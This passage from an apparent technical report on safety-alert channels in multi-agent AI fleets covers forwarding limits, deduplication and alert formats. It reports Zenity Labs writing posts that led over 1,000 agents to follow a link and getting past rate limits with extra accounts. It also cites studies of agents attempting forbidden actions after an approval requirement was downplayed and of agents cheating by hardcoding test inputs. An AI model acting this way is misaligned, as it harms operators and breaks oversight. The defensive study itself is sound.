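Designers also have to decide what an agent does when it reaches its limit. *POIROT* (2026) describes teams of agents that work out which of them caused a failure. Each agent may call its language model up to eight times. If it still has not voted, the program orders it to name a culprit immediately. This guarantees that the discussion ends, but in an alert network it could lead an undecided agent to make an accusation. Letting the agent answer "undetermined" would also guarantee an end to the discussion.

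### Acknowledgements

A single notice can prompt many replies. Suppose the company's operator posts a warning in the shared channel and all 60 agents write "received". Each reply is read by the other 59 agents, which makes 3,540 readings. Every reading costs money and takes up some of the limited text that a model can consider at once. If each agent also thanked the other 59 separately for their replies, there would be 3,540 new messages and 208,860 more readings.

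Attackers have used this effect against computer networks. They send one request to all the machines on a network, with the victim's address forged as the return address, and every machine replies to the victim. Someone who forged a notice in A's name and asked for acknowledgement could flood A with replies in the same way.

An acknowledgement cap limits how many acknowledgements a notice may produce, and in a shared channel the limit can be one. Each agent's software sends a receipt to a collecting program, and the other agents don't see these receipts. The program then posts a single message, such as "delivered to 58 of 60 agents, not to agents 12 and 41". Each agent reads that one message instead of 59 separate replies. The sender also learns which agents still need the warning, which would be hard to work out from a long list of replies.

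OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, already filters out one kind of empty reply. By default, it wakes each agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist. An agent that finds nothing to do replies with a fixed phrase, which the software discards.

A receipt shows only that the notice arrived. Like a forwarded copy, it is no evidence against agent B, and neither is a reply of "agreed" from an agent that has checked nothing. If 60 agents send such replies and a program counts them all as positive, agent A's accusation will appear to have 60 supporters. The message that collects the replies should therefore list deliveries and checks separately, and a check should count only if the agent reports what it looked at.

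The cap should apply only to replies that carry no new information. An agent that knows about the scheduled maintenance must be able to tell the group, even if 60 others have already answered.

### What WhatsApp's limits achieved

The best-documented forwarding limits apply to people. The messaging service WhatsApp (2018) tested a limit for six months and in January 2019 restricted all users to forwarding a message to five chats at once. WhatsApp later reported that its limits had reduced forwarding worldwide by 25%. In April 2020 it began limiting users to one chat at a time when they forwarded a message that had already been forwarded more than five times (MacRumors, 2020). The number of these highly forwarded messages fell by 70% within about two weeks, according to a company statement in The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020).

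These before-and-after figures come from the company itself, and traffic on its service was changing quickly in the first weeks of the pandemic. They count messages and do not measure how many people held false beliefs. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them, and the figures do not separate false messages from true ones. The company acknowledged that people also forward helpful information.

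Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated the effect of forwarding limits. They collected data from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The largest set covered 5,839 Indian groups with more than 360,000 users. They used the data to build networks, connecting groups that had a member in common. In the simulation, anyone who saw a message might start sharing it with up to 5, 20 or 256 groups, depending on the limit being tested. The limit of five slowed the spread by a factor of up to 100 compared with the limit of 256, but a sufficiently catchy message still spread through the whole network quickly.

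In the basic version of the model, people never lose interest in a message, so a limit can delay the spread but hardly prevent it. Melo and colleagues therefore gave messages a limited lifetime. With the limit of five, a message that lasted 100 steps reached more than half of the users, and one that lasted 150 steps was usually shared by almost everyone. At around 50 steps, many users had seen the message but not yet shared it, so blocking it then could still have prevented most of the sharing. In an alert network, the delay is useful if somebody uses it to check the claim.

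The limit of five also allows more than it seems to, because a group chat counts as one recipient. A WhatsApp group could have 256 members at the time, so a single forward to five groups could reach almost 1,280 people. The fleet's shared channel would likewise count as one recipient although it has 60 agents in it, so a recipient limit for agents has to count the readers.

The limits carry over to agents even less well because they apply to each act of forwarding, so a determined user can get around them by forwarding again. MacRumors points out that this takes a lot of repetitive manual effort. An agent, however, can write a short program that does it in seconds. For agents, the software should count all the recipients an agent has sent a notice to, across separate messages.

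WhatsApp's label for highly forwarded messages would be easier to copy. The label is a double arrow, which shows that a message did not come from a close contact. A safety notice could show how many times it has been passed on, so that recipients would know the sender probably did not see the problem firsthand. Like the double arrow, this count would not indicate whether the claim is true.

### What happened on Moltbook

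Moltbook, the social network for agents, had several of these limits in early 2026, but messages could still pile up there without a chain of relays. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected over 40 days. In 85.6% of conversations, no reply ever received a reply. Comments therefore seldom set off further comments, but some posts still had enormous numbers of them.

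Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports posts with between 43,000 and 113,000 comments. Moltbook's instructions told agents to check the site every 30 minutes, and some posts stayed at the top of the list for more than 17 days. Agents kept fetching the same posts and commenting again. An agent that did so at every check would leave 816 comments in 17 days, and about 140 such agents would be enough to produce 113,000 comments. Votes didn't accumulate like this because an agent's second vote cancelled its first.

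*MoltGraph* (2026) reports that one agent's three posts drew an average of 1,064 comments each, from 372 different accounts. Counting each comment as a separate agent would overestimate the number of participants almost threefold.

Even the number of accounts is a poor guide to how many people are involved. Wiz, a security company that found Moltbook's database open to anyone, reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners. That is an average of about 88 agents per owner, and nothing limited how fast a person could register more. A limit of 100 comments per account per day would have allowed the average owner about 8,800 comments a day.

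Moltbook introduced that limit on 31 January, with a 20-second pause between comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues saw no effect in the overall data and suggest that a wave of new agents hid it. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) points to a simpler explanation. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in its data, more than 118,000 of them on 5 February alone. The limit allowed the four accounts 400 comments that day, so the site can't have been enforcing it on them.

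Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts, because when two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. But the comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which Li notes could also mean several operators or a deliberately varied script. After Moltbook intervened, the four accounts' share of comments fell to 0.5%.

Another of Moltbook's limits does seem to have worked. From 8 February, agents could make only 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the average new agent's first-day actions fell 88%, from 32.9 to 4.0. Nearly three times as many agents joined in the period after the change, so total first-day actions fell less, by about two-thirds. There was no comparison group, and the days before the change had been exceptionally busy. The average new agent still made 3.57 posts,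 more than the rule allowed.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits change agents' behaviour and soft guidance doesn't, but their data suggest that the wording and placement of an instruction matter too. In March, Moltbook rewrote the checklist that agents follow at every visit and told them not to post just because some time had passed. Daily posts fell by 48%, though the data cover only four days after the change. Agents had ignored advice to vote for good posts when it was in a background document, but voted somewhat more once it was in the checklist. Such instructions can reduce the number of routine notices, but to stop an operator who posts through a script, the server has to refuse the messages.

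### Would a true warning get through?

All these limits also apply to true warnings. Suppose an intruder has taken control of B and will delete the backups in ten minutes. A sees this happening, and agent D needs to know because it is about to overwrite the last good copy elsewhere.

With a limit of two hops and five random recipients, D has about a 41% chance of hearing from anyone in time. The chance is lower if D belongs to another team, because A and its colleagues will mostly write to one another. A recipient limit also favors agents on the same team, and it is fragile because if each agent may tell only one other, one switched-off agent ends the chain.

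Forward-once does better, because D can expect about five copies and needs only one. The extra copies add no evidence, but they protect against loss. The rule fails for agents that few others write to, because if their only copy is lost, they may never get another.

A rate limit can block A's own warning. If A has used up its tokens on minor reports, it may have to wait ten minutes for another, and by then the backups are gone. Agents that see the most hazards are the most likely to run out. Moltbook's strict limits for newcomers would similarly hold back an agent that found a serious problem on its first day. An acknowledgement cap lets the warning through, but without a collected receipt A would not know that D had missed it.

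How often agents read the channel matters as much as any limit. When Zenity Labs studied Moltbook, a new post stayed in the list of newest posts for five to ten minutes, so an agent that checked every half hour had at best a one-in-three chance of seeing it there. But more frequent checks did not help Moltbook as a whole. After Moltbook shortened the interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes in early February, agents posted so much more that the share of posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32%.

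Reporting directly to the coordinator avoids most of these problems. A sends the coordinator one message, and the coordinator warns the other 59 agents, or 58 if it leaves out B. The warning reaches everyone within two hops and takes at most 60 messages. WhatsApp did something comparable in 2020. While restricting forwards, it worked with the World Health Organization and more than 20 national health ministries, which sent hundreds of millions of messages directly to people who had asked for information. This route depends entirely on the coordinator, which may be offline or under the intruder's control, so limited relaying is still useful as a backup.

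The company could also reserve a channel for urgent notices, with its own token bucket and immediate delivery. People would try to abuse it. Xie and colleagues' false claims worked best when they looked like company policy or urgent security fixes. Zenity Labs tested different kinds of posts on its own agents, which skipped those that pushed aggressively for a response. Posts that read like audit reports or discussed how to configure agents attracted attention. Zenity Labs then used these findings to write posts that got more than 1,000 agents to follow a link in under a week. The link was harmless, but a false safety notice could use the same style.

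A small allowance would limit the damage. If each agent may send one urgent notice a day, the fleet can produce at most 60 a day. The allowance has to belong to each owner rather than each account, or the average Moltbook owner would have 88 allowances. In a company, the operator normally creates the accounts, but an agent that can start other agents could gain more allowances that way, so the agents it starts should share its allowance.

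Zenity Labs got around Moltbook's limit of one post every 30 minutes by opening more accounts. It also used its accounts to vote for its own posts so that they would look credible. An urgent channel should therefore ignore votes and replies when ordering notices for delivery. The urgent label should only speed up delivery, so that one agent's warning about another reaches the coordinator at once but still counts as one observation.

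## Removing duplicates without losing new evidence

A forward-once rule or a daily allowance of urgent notices works only if the software can tell when two messages are the same notice. If its test is too strict, it treats every reworded copy as new, and if the test is too loose, it discards real warnings as duplicates.

### Four tests of sameness

Suppose three notices reach the company's channel on the night B switches off the backup check. Each has text and a separate field for the log entry it is based on.

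1. Agent A writes "B is sabotaging the backups" and cites e1, the entry that shows B switching off the check.
2. Agent D, which has only read A's post, writes "Agent B seems to be disabling our backups" and also cites e1.
3. Agent C reuses A's sentence, "B is sabotaging the backups", but cites e2, an entry in the storage server's log that shows B deleting last night's copy.

The other agents need notices 1 and 3, while notice 2 adds nothing. Scheduled maintenance would explain e1, but not why B deleted a backup.

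The simplest test compares message identifiers. It catches a message that the network delivered twice or that is going round in a loop. But D and C wrote new messages with new identifiers, so the test keeps all three.

A second test checks for exact copies by turning each text into a short code, called a hash, and dropping any text whose hash matches an earlier one. This test keeps notice 2, because D changed the words, and drops notice 3, which is the opposite of what the agents need.

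Software can also compare meaning. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how close two lists are. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, the software would probably drop notice 2 as a duplicate and would certainly drop notice 3, whose text is identical to A's.

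The remaining test is whether two notices make the same claim based on the same observation. D's notice adds neither a new claim nor a new observation. C's notice makes the same claim based on a new observation, so it stays.

| Test | Notice 2 (new words, old evidence) | Notice 3 (old words, new evidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Message identifier | Keeps | Keeps |
| Exact text | Keeps | Drops |
| Similar meaning | Drops | Drops |
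| Same claim and observation | Drops | Keeps |

Only this last test gives the right result, but it also requires the most from the agents, because they have to identify the evidence for each notice in a form that software can compare.

### How a message changes along a chain of models

Exact matching can miss duplicates because language models tend to rewrite the messages they relay. Researchers study this with a version of the children's game of telephone, in which each model receives a text, writes its own version and passes that to the next. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) borrowed the method from research on human culture.

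In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) sent a 195-word news article about library repairs through a chain of 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message and an instruction to share the important parts. The researchers tracked 26 of the article's details and ran the chain 100 times. On average, fewer than nine details survived, and the text shrank to about 50 words. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps.

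The city's name was kept every time, but percentages, quotations and hedges such as "likely to increase" mostly disappeared within one to three steps. This would be bad for a safety notice, because B's name would tend to remain after the words that mark the claim as a guess were gone. Readers rated the final version as more credible than the original, although they learned fewer facts from it.

However, the instruction given to the agents matters a great deal. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) told each agent to reissue the complete message instead of picking out the important parts. Each message held twelve facts and passed through six agents. With a strong model, at least 97% of the facts survived in every format tested, and all of them survived when the instruction was to convey every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters kept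 only 61% to 82%.

Zeng tested whether facts survived relaying both by searching for the original wording and by having a strong model answer questions from the relayed message. The differences between the results show what a text filter would get wrong. When the strong model wrote the facts as a list of labels and values, the wording search found 8 percentage points fewer facts than the questions did, because the model had kept those facts but reworded them. With the small model, the wording search found more facts than the questions did in three of the five formats. Zeng attributes this to the model keeping the original words but attaching them to the wrong things.

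A looser word comparison has the same weakness. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) gives the example of "The cat sat on a mat." Measures based on shared words typically rate "The mat sat on a cat" as closer to that sentence than "My cat sat on a rug." In the fleet, a filter using such a measure could treat "A stopped B" and "B stopped A" as the same notice.

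### Similar meaning can hide an opposite claim

Embedding models handle paraphrase better, but they have trouble with small words that reverse a sentence's meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants that are identical except that one has "may" where the other has "may very well". Their cosine similarity is 0.96. Negating one of them, so that they contradict each other, raises the similarity to 0.98.

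The effect is probably smaller in short messages, where one word makes up more of the text, but *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) treats failure to detect negation as a general weakness of these models, because similarity is usually defined mainly by topic. This weakness is serious in an alert channel. If A posts that B sabotaged the backups and another agent replies that B did not, a similarity filter could discard the correction as a duplicate of the accusation.

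Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because even a threshold of 0.97 would merge the contradictory grant sentences. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, the final text had a similarity of about 0.78 to the article it came from. A threshold low enough to recognise those relays would also merge the grant sentences, although the two studies used different texts, so their scores are not strictly comparable.

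Embedding models can also be unreliable for comparing numbers. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that for 19 of 24 models, the similarity of two numbers depended more on how they were written than on how far apart they were. Log entries 48213 and 48231, for example, look alike but may describe unrelated events. Software should therefore compare reference numbers character by character, even if it uses an embedding model for the rest of the notice.

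Two notices can also agree on the facts but differ in what they require. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks they were not yet allowed to finish, for example because a security team had not approved sending a document. One model identified the obstacle. In a second step, the work was written up for another agent, which had only the write-up to act on. In one case the write-up mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the agent asked to send the document.

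The agent tried to take the forbidden action in 61% of cases when the write-up left the obstacle for somebody else to deal with later, but never when it received the original description. The tasks were synthetic, and Sun and colleagues chose write-ups that would stress-test the requirement, so the rates do not carry over to ordinary work. But most filters would treat "don't overwrite the old backup until the operator approves" and "operator approval for the overwrite is still outstanding" as near-duplicates. If the software kept only the second, agents might overwrite the backup without approval.

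### One record for each claim

A better method stops comparing messages with one another and compares each message with what the group already knows. A collecting program keeps one record for every claim. The record holds the original notice, the set of observations that bear on the claim, and a severity level. When a notice arrives, the program does the following:

1. It looks for a record of the same claim: the same agent, the same act, the same target and roughly the same time. If there is none, it opens one.
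2. It looks up every observation that the notice cites and gives each a fixed name, such as the log and the entry number.
3. It merges those observations with the set on record. An observation already in the set changes nothing.
4. If the set has grown or the severity has changed, it sends a new broadcast to the group. Otherwise it notes who sent the notice and when, and stays quiet.

The merging step is a set union. Notice 1 opens a record with the set {e1}, and the program broadcasts it. Notice 2 gives {e1} ∪ {e1} = {e1}, so the program broadcasts nothing. Notice 3 gives {e1} ∪ {e2} = {e1, e2}, and the program broadcasts the new entry.

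A union gives the same result regardless of the order the notices arrive in or how often they repeat, which is useful in a network where messages get lost or delayed. If two copies of the program each miss some notices, they can later merge their sets and end up with the same record.

The number of broadcasts no longer depends on how many notices the agents send. If all 60 agents send five notices each and all 300 cite the same observation, e1, the group gets one broadcast. If the notices cite ten different observations, the group gets at most ten broadcasts, plus any for changes in severity.

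There has to be a limit on how often severity can trigger a new broadcast, or agents could keep forcing broadcasts by calling the same facts more and more urgent. If there are four levels and the program rebroadcasts a claim only when a notice exceeds the highest level so far, agents can cause at most three extra broadcasts per claim. Lowering the level could be left to the coordinator. The level also has to be a separate field, because a notice's tone changes as agents pass it on. Ghafouri and Ferrara passed on ten versions of a text about sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 steps, all ten expressed close to the same moderate confidence, about 4.4 on a scale of 0 to 10.

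The set must include observations that count against the claim. If another agent cites the maintenance schedule, that is new evidence about what B was doing, and it should reach everyone who heard the accusation. The program can mark each observation as for or against the claim, but a new observation of either kind makes the set grow.

The program should write its second broadcast from the log entries and A's original notice, not from its first broadcast. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models and found that most of the information lost between agents disappeared when they summarised earlier summaries. Writing each summary from the original record prevented most of that loss. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the program should also copy any stop order word for word. Restoring the full description of the obstacle to damaged write-ups cut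 forbidden actions from 85% to zero, and in a separate comparison the stop label alone had the same effect.

The first step, deciding which notices make the same claim, is the weakest because another language model will probably have to do it for messages in ordinary language. If the model opens two records for one claim, the group gets an unnecessary broadcast. If it puts two different claims into one record, the second notice could disappear, but only if it cites nothing new. A new observation still makes the set grow, so the warning goes out, although under the wrong heading. This is an advantage over a similarity filter, where a wrong match silently deletes the notice. If a match is uncertain, the program should open a separate record.

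### Invented evidence

An agent that invents log entries can use this method against the group. Each invented entry looks new, so a hundred of them would produce a hundred broadcasts from the collecting program, which agents have reason to trust. If the agent kept repeating the same sentence, a simple text filter would work better.

Relaying agents are unlikely to catch an invented detail. Zeng replaced a name in the middle of a chain with a plausible wrong one, then had the small model relay the message three more times. The wrong name was still in the final message in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, and tidy formats preserved it as reliably as they preserved facts. Nothing else in the message indicated the right name, so no relaying agent could have corrected it from the text.

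The program therefore has to fetch every cited entry from the log itself. If it can't find e3, it leaves e3 out of the set and marks the notice as unsupported. It should still keep the notice, because the log may be slow or the intruder may have erased the entry. The coordinator can review unsupported notices without alerting the whole group.

An agent may have created an entry in response to the claim, as with the contact file in the AI Village, so the program should check who can write to the source and whether the entry is older than the accusation. If B's accuser can edit the log, an entry in it is no better evidence than the accuser's word. If an intruder controls the log, the program will count forged entries as genuine.

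Some agents see things that leave no log entry. For example, A might have watched B's screen. The program can store that as an observation too, identified by the witness, the time and what the witness saw, but it has no log entry to check the observation against. A dishonest agent could then submit a new "sighting" every minute. Limiting each witness to one observation per event prevents this, unless the agent recruits others.

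### Two witnesses of one event

Suppose A and C both watch B switch off the check, and each reports it. Both reports describe the same event, so a program that identified observations by event would discard C's report as a duplicate. But C could have contradicted A, so its agreement is new evidence. As the earlier calculation showed, a second independent report can greatly raise the probability that an accusation is true.

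But if A and C had both read e1, C's report would add almost nothing. The program has to record where the information entered the system as well as what happened, so that it can distinguish two separate observations from two readings of the same log entry.

| What the two notices rest on | New observation? |
|---|---|
| Both agents read entry e1 | No |
| Both agents watched B themselves | Yes |
| One command by B left entries in two logs fed by the same program | No |
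| One agent saw the check go off, the other saw B delete a copy | Yes |

A single command often leaves traces in several logs, so software that counts entries would treat one observation as three or four. Someone who knows the system has to tell the program which logs depend on the same source.

Even after duplicates are correctly removed, the remaining observations should not be counted as votes, because witnesses can make the same mistake and none of them saw B's motive. A broadcast should therefore list the observations instead of giving their number.

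Agents reporting what they saw themselves can also cause a flood of alerts. If all the other agents were watching B, the program would send 59 broadcasts within seconds, each with a new observation. Operators of large computer systems have had this problem for years.

### How Alertmanager handles a flood

Prometheus is a widely used open-source program that monitors computers and raises an alert when a measurement crosses a limit. A companion program, Alertmanager, controls which alerts reach people. It identifies each alert by its labels, which are fixed fields such as the names of the fault and the machine, so alerts with the same labels count as duplicates even if their descriptions are worded differently.

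Grouping is the main tool for removing duplicate alerts. Prometheus' guide *Alertmanager* gives the example of a network fault that cuts off half of a company's services from their database. Each of those services raises an alert, so hundreds arrive at once. The operator can set the Alertmanager program to group them by fault and by cluster (a set of machines that work together). The engineer on duty then gets one message that lists all the affected services.

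Three settings control when Alertmanager sends messages, and Prometheus' *Configuration* reference gives their defaults. Alertmanager waits 30 seconds before the first message about a group, so that related alerts can join it. If new alerts join later, it waits five minutes between messages. If nothing changes, it repeats the message every four hours until the fault ends. A fault reported every minute for a day would produce 1,440 alerts but only six messages.

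Suppose A's notice arrives in the fleet at 02:00 and C's at 02:02. With the default settings, the group would hear about e1 at 02:00:30 and about e2 at 02:05:30. If nobody fixed the problem and no more evidence came in, a reminder would follow at about 06:05. One or two messages would cover the 59 witnesses. But if an intruder deleted the last copy at 02:05, the warning about e2 would come 30 seconds too late, so severe notices need shorter waits.

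The result depends on the labels. If they include the log entry, Alertmanager treats e2 as a new alert in the group and reports it after the five-minute wait. If they include only B and the backups, Alertmanager treats e2 as a duplicate of the alert it already has and doesn't report it until the four-hour repeat.

Even when Alertmanager sends the update, the next program may discard it. rosaLux161 (2020), in *Grouping of alarms (group_interval, group_wait and repeat_interval)*, a post in a forum for Prometheus users, describes missing messages about web pages that were down. Emails worked, but the paging service OpsGenie identified messages by their group's labels, so it treated an update about a group as a duplicate of the first message. Every program along the route has to identify duplicates in the same way, or people will see only the updates that the strictest filter lets through.

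Alertmanager can also mute alerts that follow from a bigger one, a feature Prometheus calls inhibition. If an entire cluster is unreachable, there is little point in sending a separate alert for each of its services. The operator writes a rule that says which alert mutes which others and which labels they must have in common. If both alerts lack a label that the rule compares, Alertmanager treats the label as matching. This is risky because an alert that doesn't name its cluster could mute others that don't name theirs.

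Grafana, a company whose monitoring software supports the same rules, warns that carelessly written rules can silently suppress alerts and make problems harder to detect. In the fleet, a rule might mute all notices about the backups while the storage server is unreachable. An intruder who disconnected the server would also silence the warning about B. The collecting program could avoid this by muting only the broadcast and still adding the notice to the record, where the coordinator can see it.

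Alertmanager can also limit the number of active alerts with the same name. When it reaches the limit, it drops new alerts but continues to process updates to existing ones. This protects the system from overload, but preserving evidence calls for favoring new alerts over updates. An attacker could fill the quota with trivial alerts so that Alertmanager drops an important one.

### The case for suppressing repeats

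Operators accept these risks because people stop responding when they get too many alarms. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025), a review of 32 publications, defines alarm fatigue as a loss of responsiveness after repeated exposure to frequent alarms or alarms that require no action. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23% of alarms in intensive care require an intervention.

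The best evidence about repeated alerts comes from doctors' offices. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed the records of 112 clinicians in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, the clinicians' software showed them almost 1.3 million reminders, such as that a patient was due for a vaccine. For a typical clinician, about a quarter of the reminders repeated one from the same year about the same patient.

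Clinicians who saw a larger share of repeated reminders accepted fewer reminders of any kind. Those with a below-average share of repeats accepted about 25% of reminders, and those with an above-average share accepted 17%. For every five percentage points more repeats, acceptance was 10% lower in relative terms. It was also 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit.

Ancker and colleagues also followed six newly introduced reminders and found no sign that clinicians tired of them over the following months. How long an alert has been in use therefore seems to matter less than whether it contains anything new, which supports suppressing repeats and keeping other alerts.

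Part of the link may run in the other direction. A reminder that a clinician dismisses can come up again at the patient's next visit, so clinicians who dismiss more reminders will also see more repeats. The study compared clinicians and did not test the effect of removing repeats. The evidence on harm is even weaker. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* found that intensive-care nurses with more alarm fatigue reported more of the problems that lead to missed care, but the correlations were weak. Michels and colleagues note that most studies measured fatigue with questionnaires, and they did not assess the studies' quality.

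The comparison with nurses is shaky because an AI agent that starts each session with a fresh context can't become desensitized to alarms over months. It may, however, give weight to copies of an alert that add no evidence. The main worry about a repeated false alarm may therefore be that agents will believe it, whereas with people it is that they will ignore the next true one.

### When a second warning helped

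Vaid's experiments on cheating are the best argument against suppressing repeated warnings among agents. A second warning reduced the number of cheating agents from 12 to 2 out of 80, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A filter that removed the second warning would have let about ten more agents cheat.

It is less clear whether that second warning was a repeat. Each agent saw the work of six teammates, one or two of whom had cheated, so two different honest teammates could have sent the warnings. In describing the method, Vaid writes that a model wrote each chat message from a fixed prompt, but does not say whether the two warnings had different senders.

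If one teammate sent both warnings, repetition alone made the difference, and a filter that removes repeats would have done harm. If two teammates sent them, the effect could also have come from seeing a second agent object. The collecting program would then have had to decide whether the second sender had examined the faulty test itself. It would have sent out the second report as a new observation if so, and withheld it if the sender had only agreed with the first.

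In either case, the agents needed little information. Their instructions already prohibited writing code for specific test inputs, and they could run the faulty test themselves. The second warning probably reminded them of a rule they knew or signaled that teammates cared about it. The algorithm doesn't account for messages like that because it counts only evidence.

A filter could also go wrong by blocking a repeated warning from agents who never received the first one. Vaid found that warnings more than halved cheating in large networks. In the grid version, each of the 256 agents had six neighbours. If the 64 honest agents were scattered at random and only their neighbours read their warnings, an ordinary agent had 1.5 honest neighbours on average, and about 17% had none. A program that treated all the warnings as one notice and let only the first through would have warned just six agents.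 To remove duplicates safely, the software must either send the remaining notice to everyone or keep track of who has received it.

Where and when a warning appeared also seemed to matter. In another experiment, an honest agent's note stood above its code in the shared work record, and 78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without the note. The record also marked the cheat as accepted, while the chat warnings that worked so well accompanied unmarked cheats, so either the place or the mark could explain why the note had so little effect. Vaid later varied the place and the mark together, and concludes that warnings worked before the system accepted a cheat and largely failed afterwards.

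A line in the record can affect what agents do if it changes the cheat's status. Fewer agents copied the cheat when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. The collecting program should therefore also broadcast a change in a claim's status, such as the coordinator's decision that B's work was scheduled, even when the observations stay the same.

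These experiments used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, and tested at most two warnings to one agent. They are not evidence that a tenth warning would help, but the advantage of early warnings is a reason not to delay alerts for long in order to group them.

### Three reasons to repeat a notice

An agent may repeat a notice because some recipients missed it, others may have forgotten it, or there is more evidence. A filter that only classifies notices as "new" or "duplicate" can't serve all these purposes, so the program needs a separate rule for each.

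The program uses delivery receipts to find agents that missed a notice. If agents 12 and 41 haven't received the warning about B, it resends the warning only to them. It also has to send current notices to agents that start work after the broadcast, because a record of past recipients would not show that these agents missed them.

An agent can also lose a warning it has received, because its software may shorten a long session into a summary. Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains give an idea of what such rewriting can remove. The program could repeat every notice on a schedule, as Alertmanager does. With a four-hour interval, 60 agents would read a single notice 360 times a day in total, and most of those agents would have nothing to do with backups. Showing the notice when an agent is about to take an action the notice concerns would require fewer readings. Agent D would see it when it tried to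 overwrite the last good copy, however long ago the broadcast was.

A reminder should be labelled, for example, "repeat, no new evidence since 02:05", so that nobody mistakes it for a second report. An update should state the new evidence, such as "B deleted last night's copy, entry e2", followed by the earlier entry. An agent that reads both can then tell that it has two observations and one reminder, even if it has seen five messages.

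Marking a warning as a repeat might also make it a weaker reminder. Vaid's agents may have responded to the second warning because it looked like it came from another source, and nobody seems to have tested whether a labelled repeat works as well. An experiment could test this by giving three groups of agents the same second warning, once from the first sender, once from a different teammate and once with a label that calls it a repeat.

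## Tying a notice to evidence, scope and expiry

Agents that see the label "repeat, no new evidence" also need to know what the first notice was based on, whom it concerned and whether it still applies. A's post, "B is sabotaging the backups", contained none of this. A could have sent the following notice instead.

| Field | A's notice |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A-17 |
| Claim | B switched off the backup check at 01:58. This may be sabotage. |
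| Subject | Agent B |
| First observer | Agent A, which saw it happen |
| Evidence | Log entry e1, with its digest |
| Confidence | Switch-off: certain. Sabotage: about 15% |
| Scope | Agents that overwrite or delete backups |
| Requested action | Keep all existing copies. Coordinator: check the maintenance schedule |
| Issued | 02:00 |
| Expires | 04:00 |
| Updates or withdraws | Nothing |

Most of these fields already exist in formats for public warnings or cybersecurity, and experience with those formats shows how each field can mislead.

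### Who saw what

The claim field separates what A saw from what A guessed, so the other agents don't repeat the guess as a fact. Some may still read "B switched off the check" as an accusation because it appears in a warning channel. The subject field gives B's fixed name, which lets software find every notice about B. But a log usually records which account gave a command, so an intruder using B's account would appear as B.

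Naming the first observer in a notice keeps agents from mistaking a relayed copy for a second, independent observation. STIX 2.1, a format for exchanging information about cyberattacks, has detailed rules for this. The current text from the standards body OASIS (2025) distinguishes observed data, which is what appeared on a system, such as a file, from a sighting, which is the conclusion someone drew from it, such as the presence of a known attacker. B's switching off the check would be observed data, and the conclusion that this was sabotage would be a sighting.

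A sighting's author counts as its observer only if the sighting lists the author as one. A separate flag marks a sighting that summarizes earlier ones, and readers should not treat such a summary as a primary source. A sighting can have a count of zero, which means someone looked and found nothing. If C was watching B and saw no sabotage, C could report a sighting of sabotage with a count of zero.

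Anyone who republishes a STIX record unchanged must keep its identifier and may not replace the author's name. Anyone who alters it must give it a new identifier and should link it to the original. These rules would keep A's name on the accusation however many agents passed it on. But they depend on the agents being honest, because D could list itself as an observer after only reading A's post.

The evidence field points to log entry e1 and includes a digest, a short code calculated from the entry's text. A recipient with access to the log can repeat the calculation, and a different result shows that the entry has changed since A read it. The digest will still match if an intruder forged e1 before A read it. It will also match if A left out the line above e1, in which the maintenance program announced its work, because the digest covers only e1.

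Confidence is the easiest field to get wrong. A might write 95% because it raises a false alarm in only 5% of harmless cases, but the right figure for sabotage is the 15% calculated earlier. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (CAP), a format for public warnings about hazards such as storms and fires, expresses confidence in words instead of numbers. "Observed" means that the event has happened or is under way, "Likely" means a probability above about 50%, and "Possible" means a lower one. The switch-off would be "Observed" and the sabotage only "Possible". A single rating would be wrong for one of them, but a CAP message can contain several blocks, each with its own rating.

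Numbers from different models may not be comparable either. Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, had two models rate the risk that each message was an attack. With the same cut-offs, Gemma 4 12B caught 85% of the attacks in a test set and Qwen3 8B caught 40%. Much of this difference came from how the models used the scale. Lower cut-offs for Qwen3, chosen on a separate set of messages, raised its detection rate to 69% and its false alarms from 1.6% to 4.1% of harmless messages.

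### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a code that the sender calculates from the notice with a secret key. Recipients check it with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the notice. This prevents a relaying agent from widening the scope or postponing the expiry without being detected. The signature only shows who made a claim, so a signed notice can still be false.

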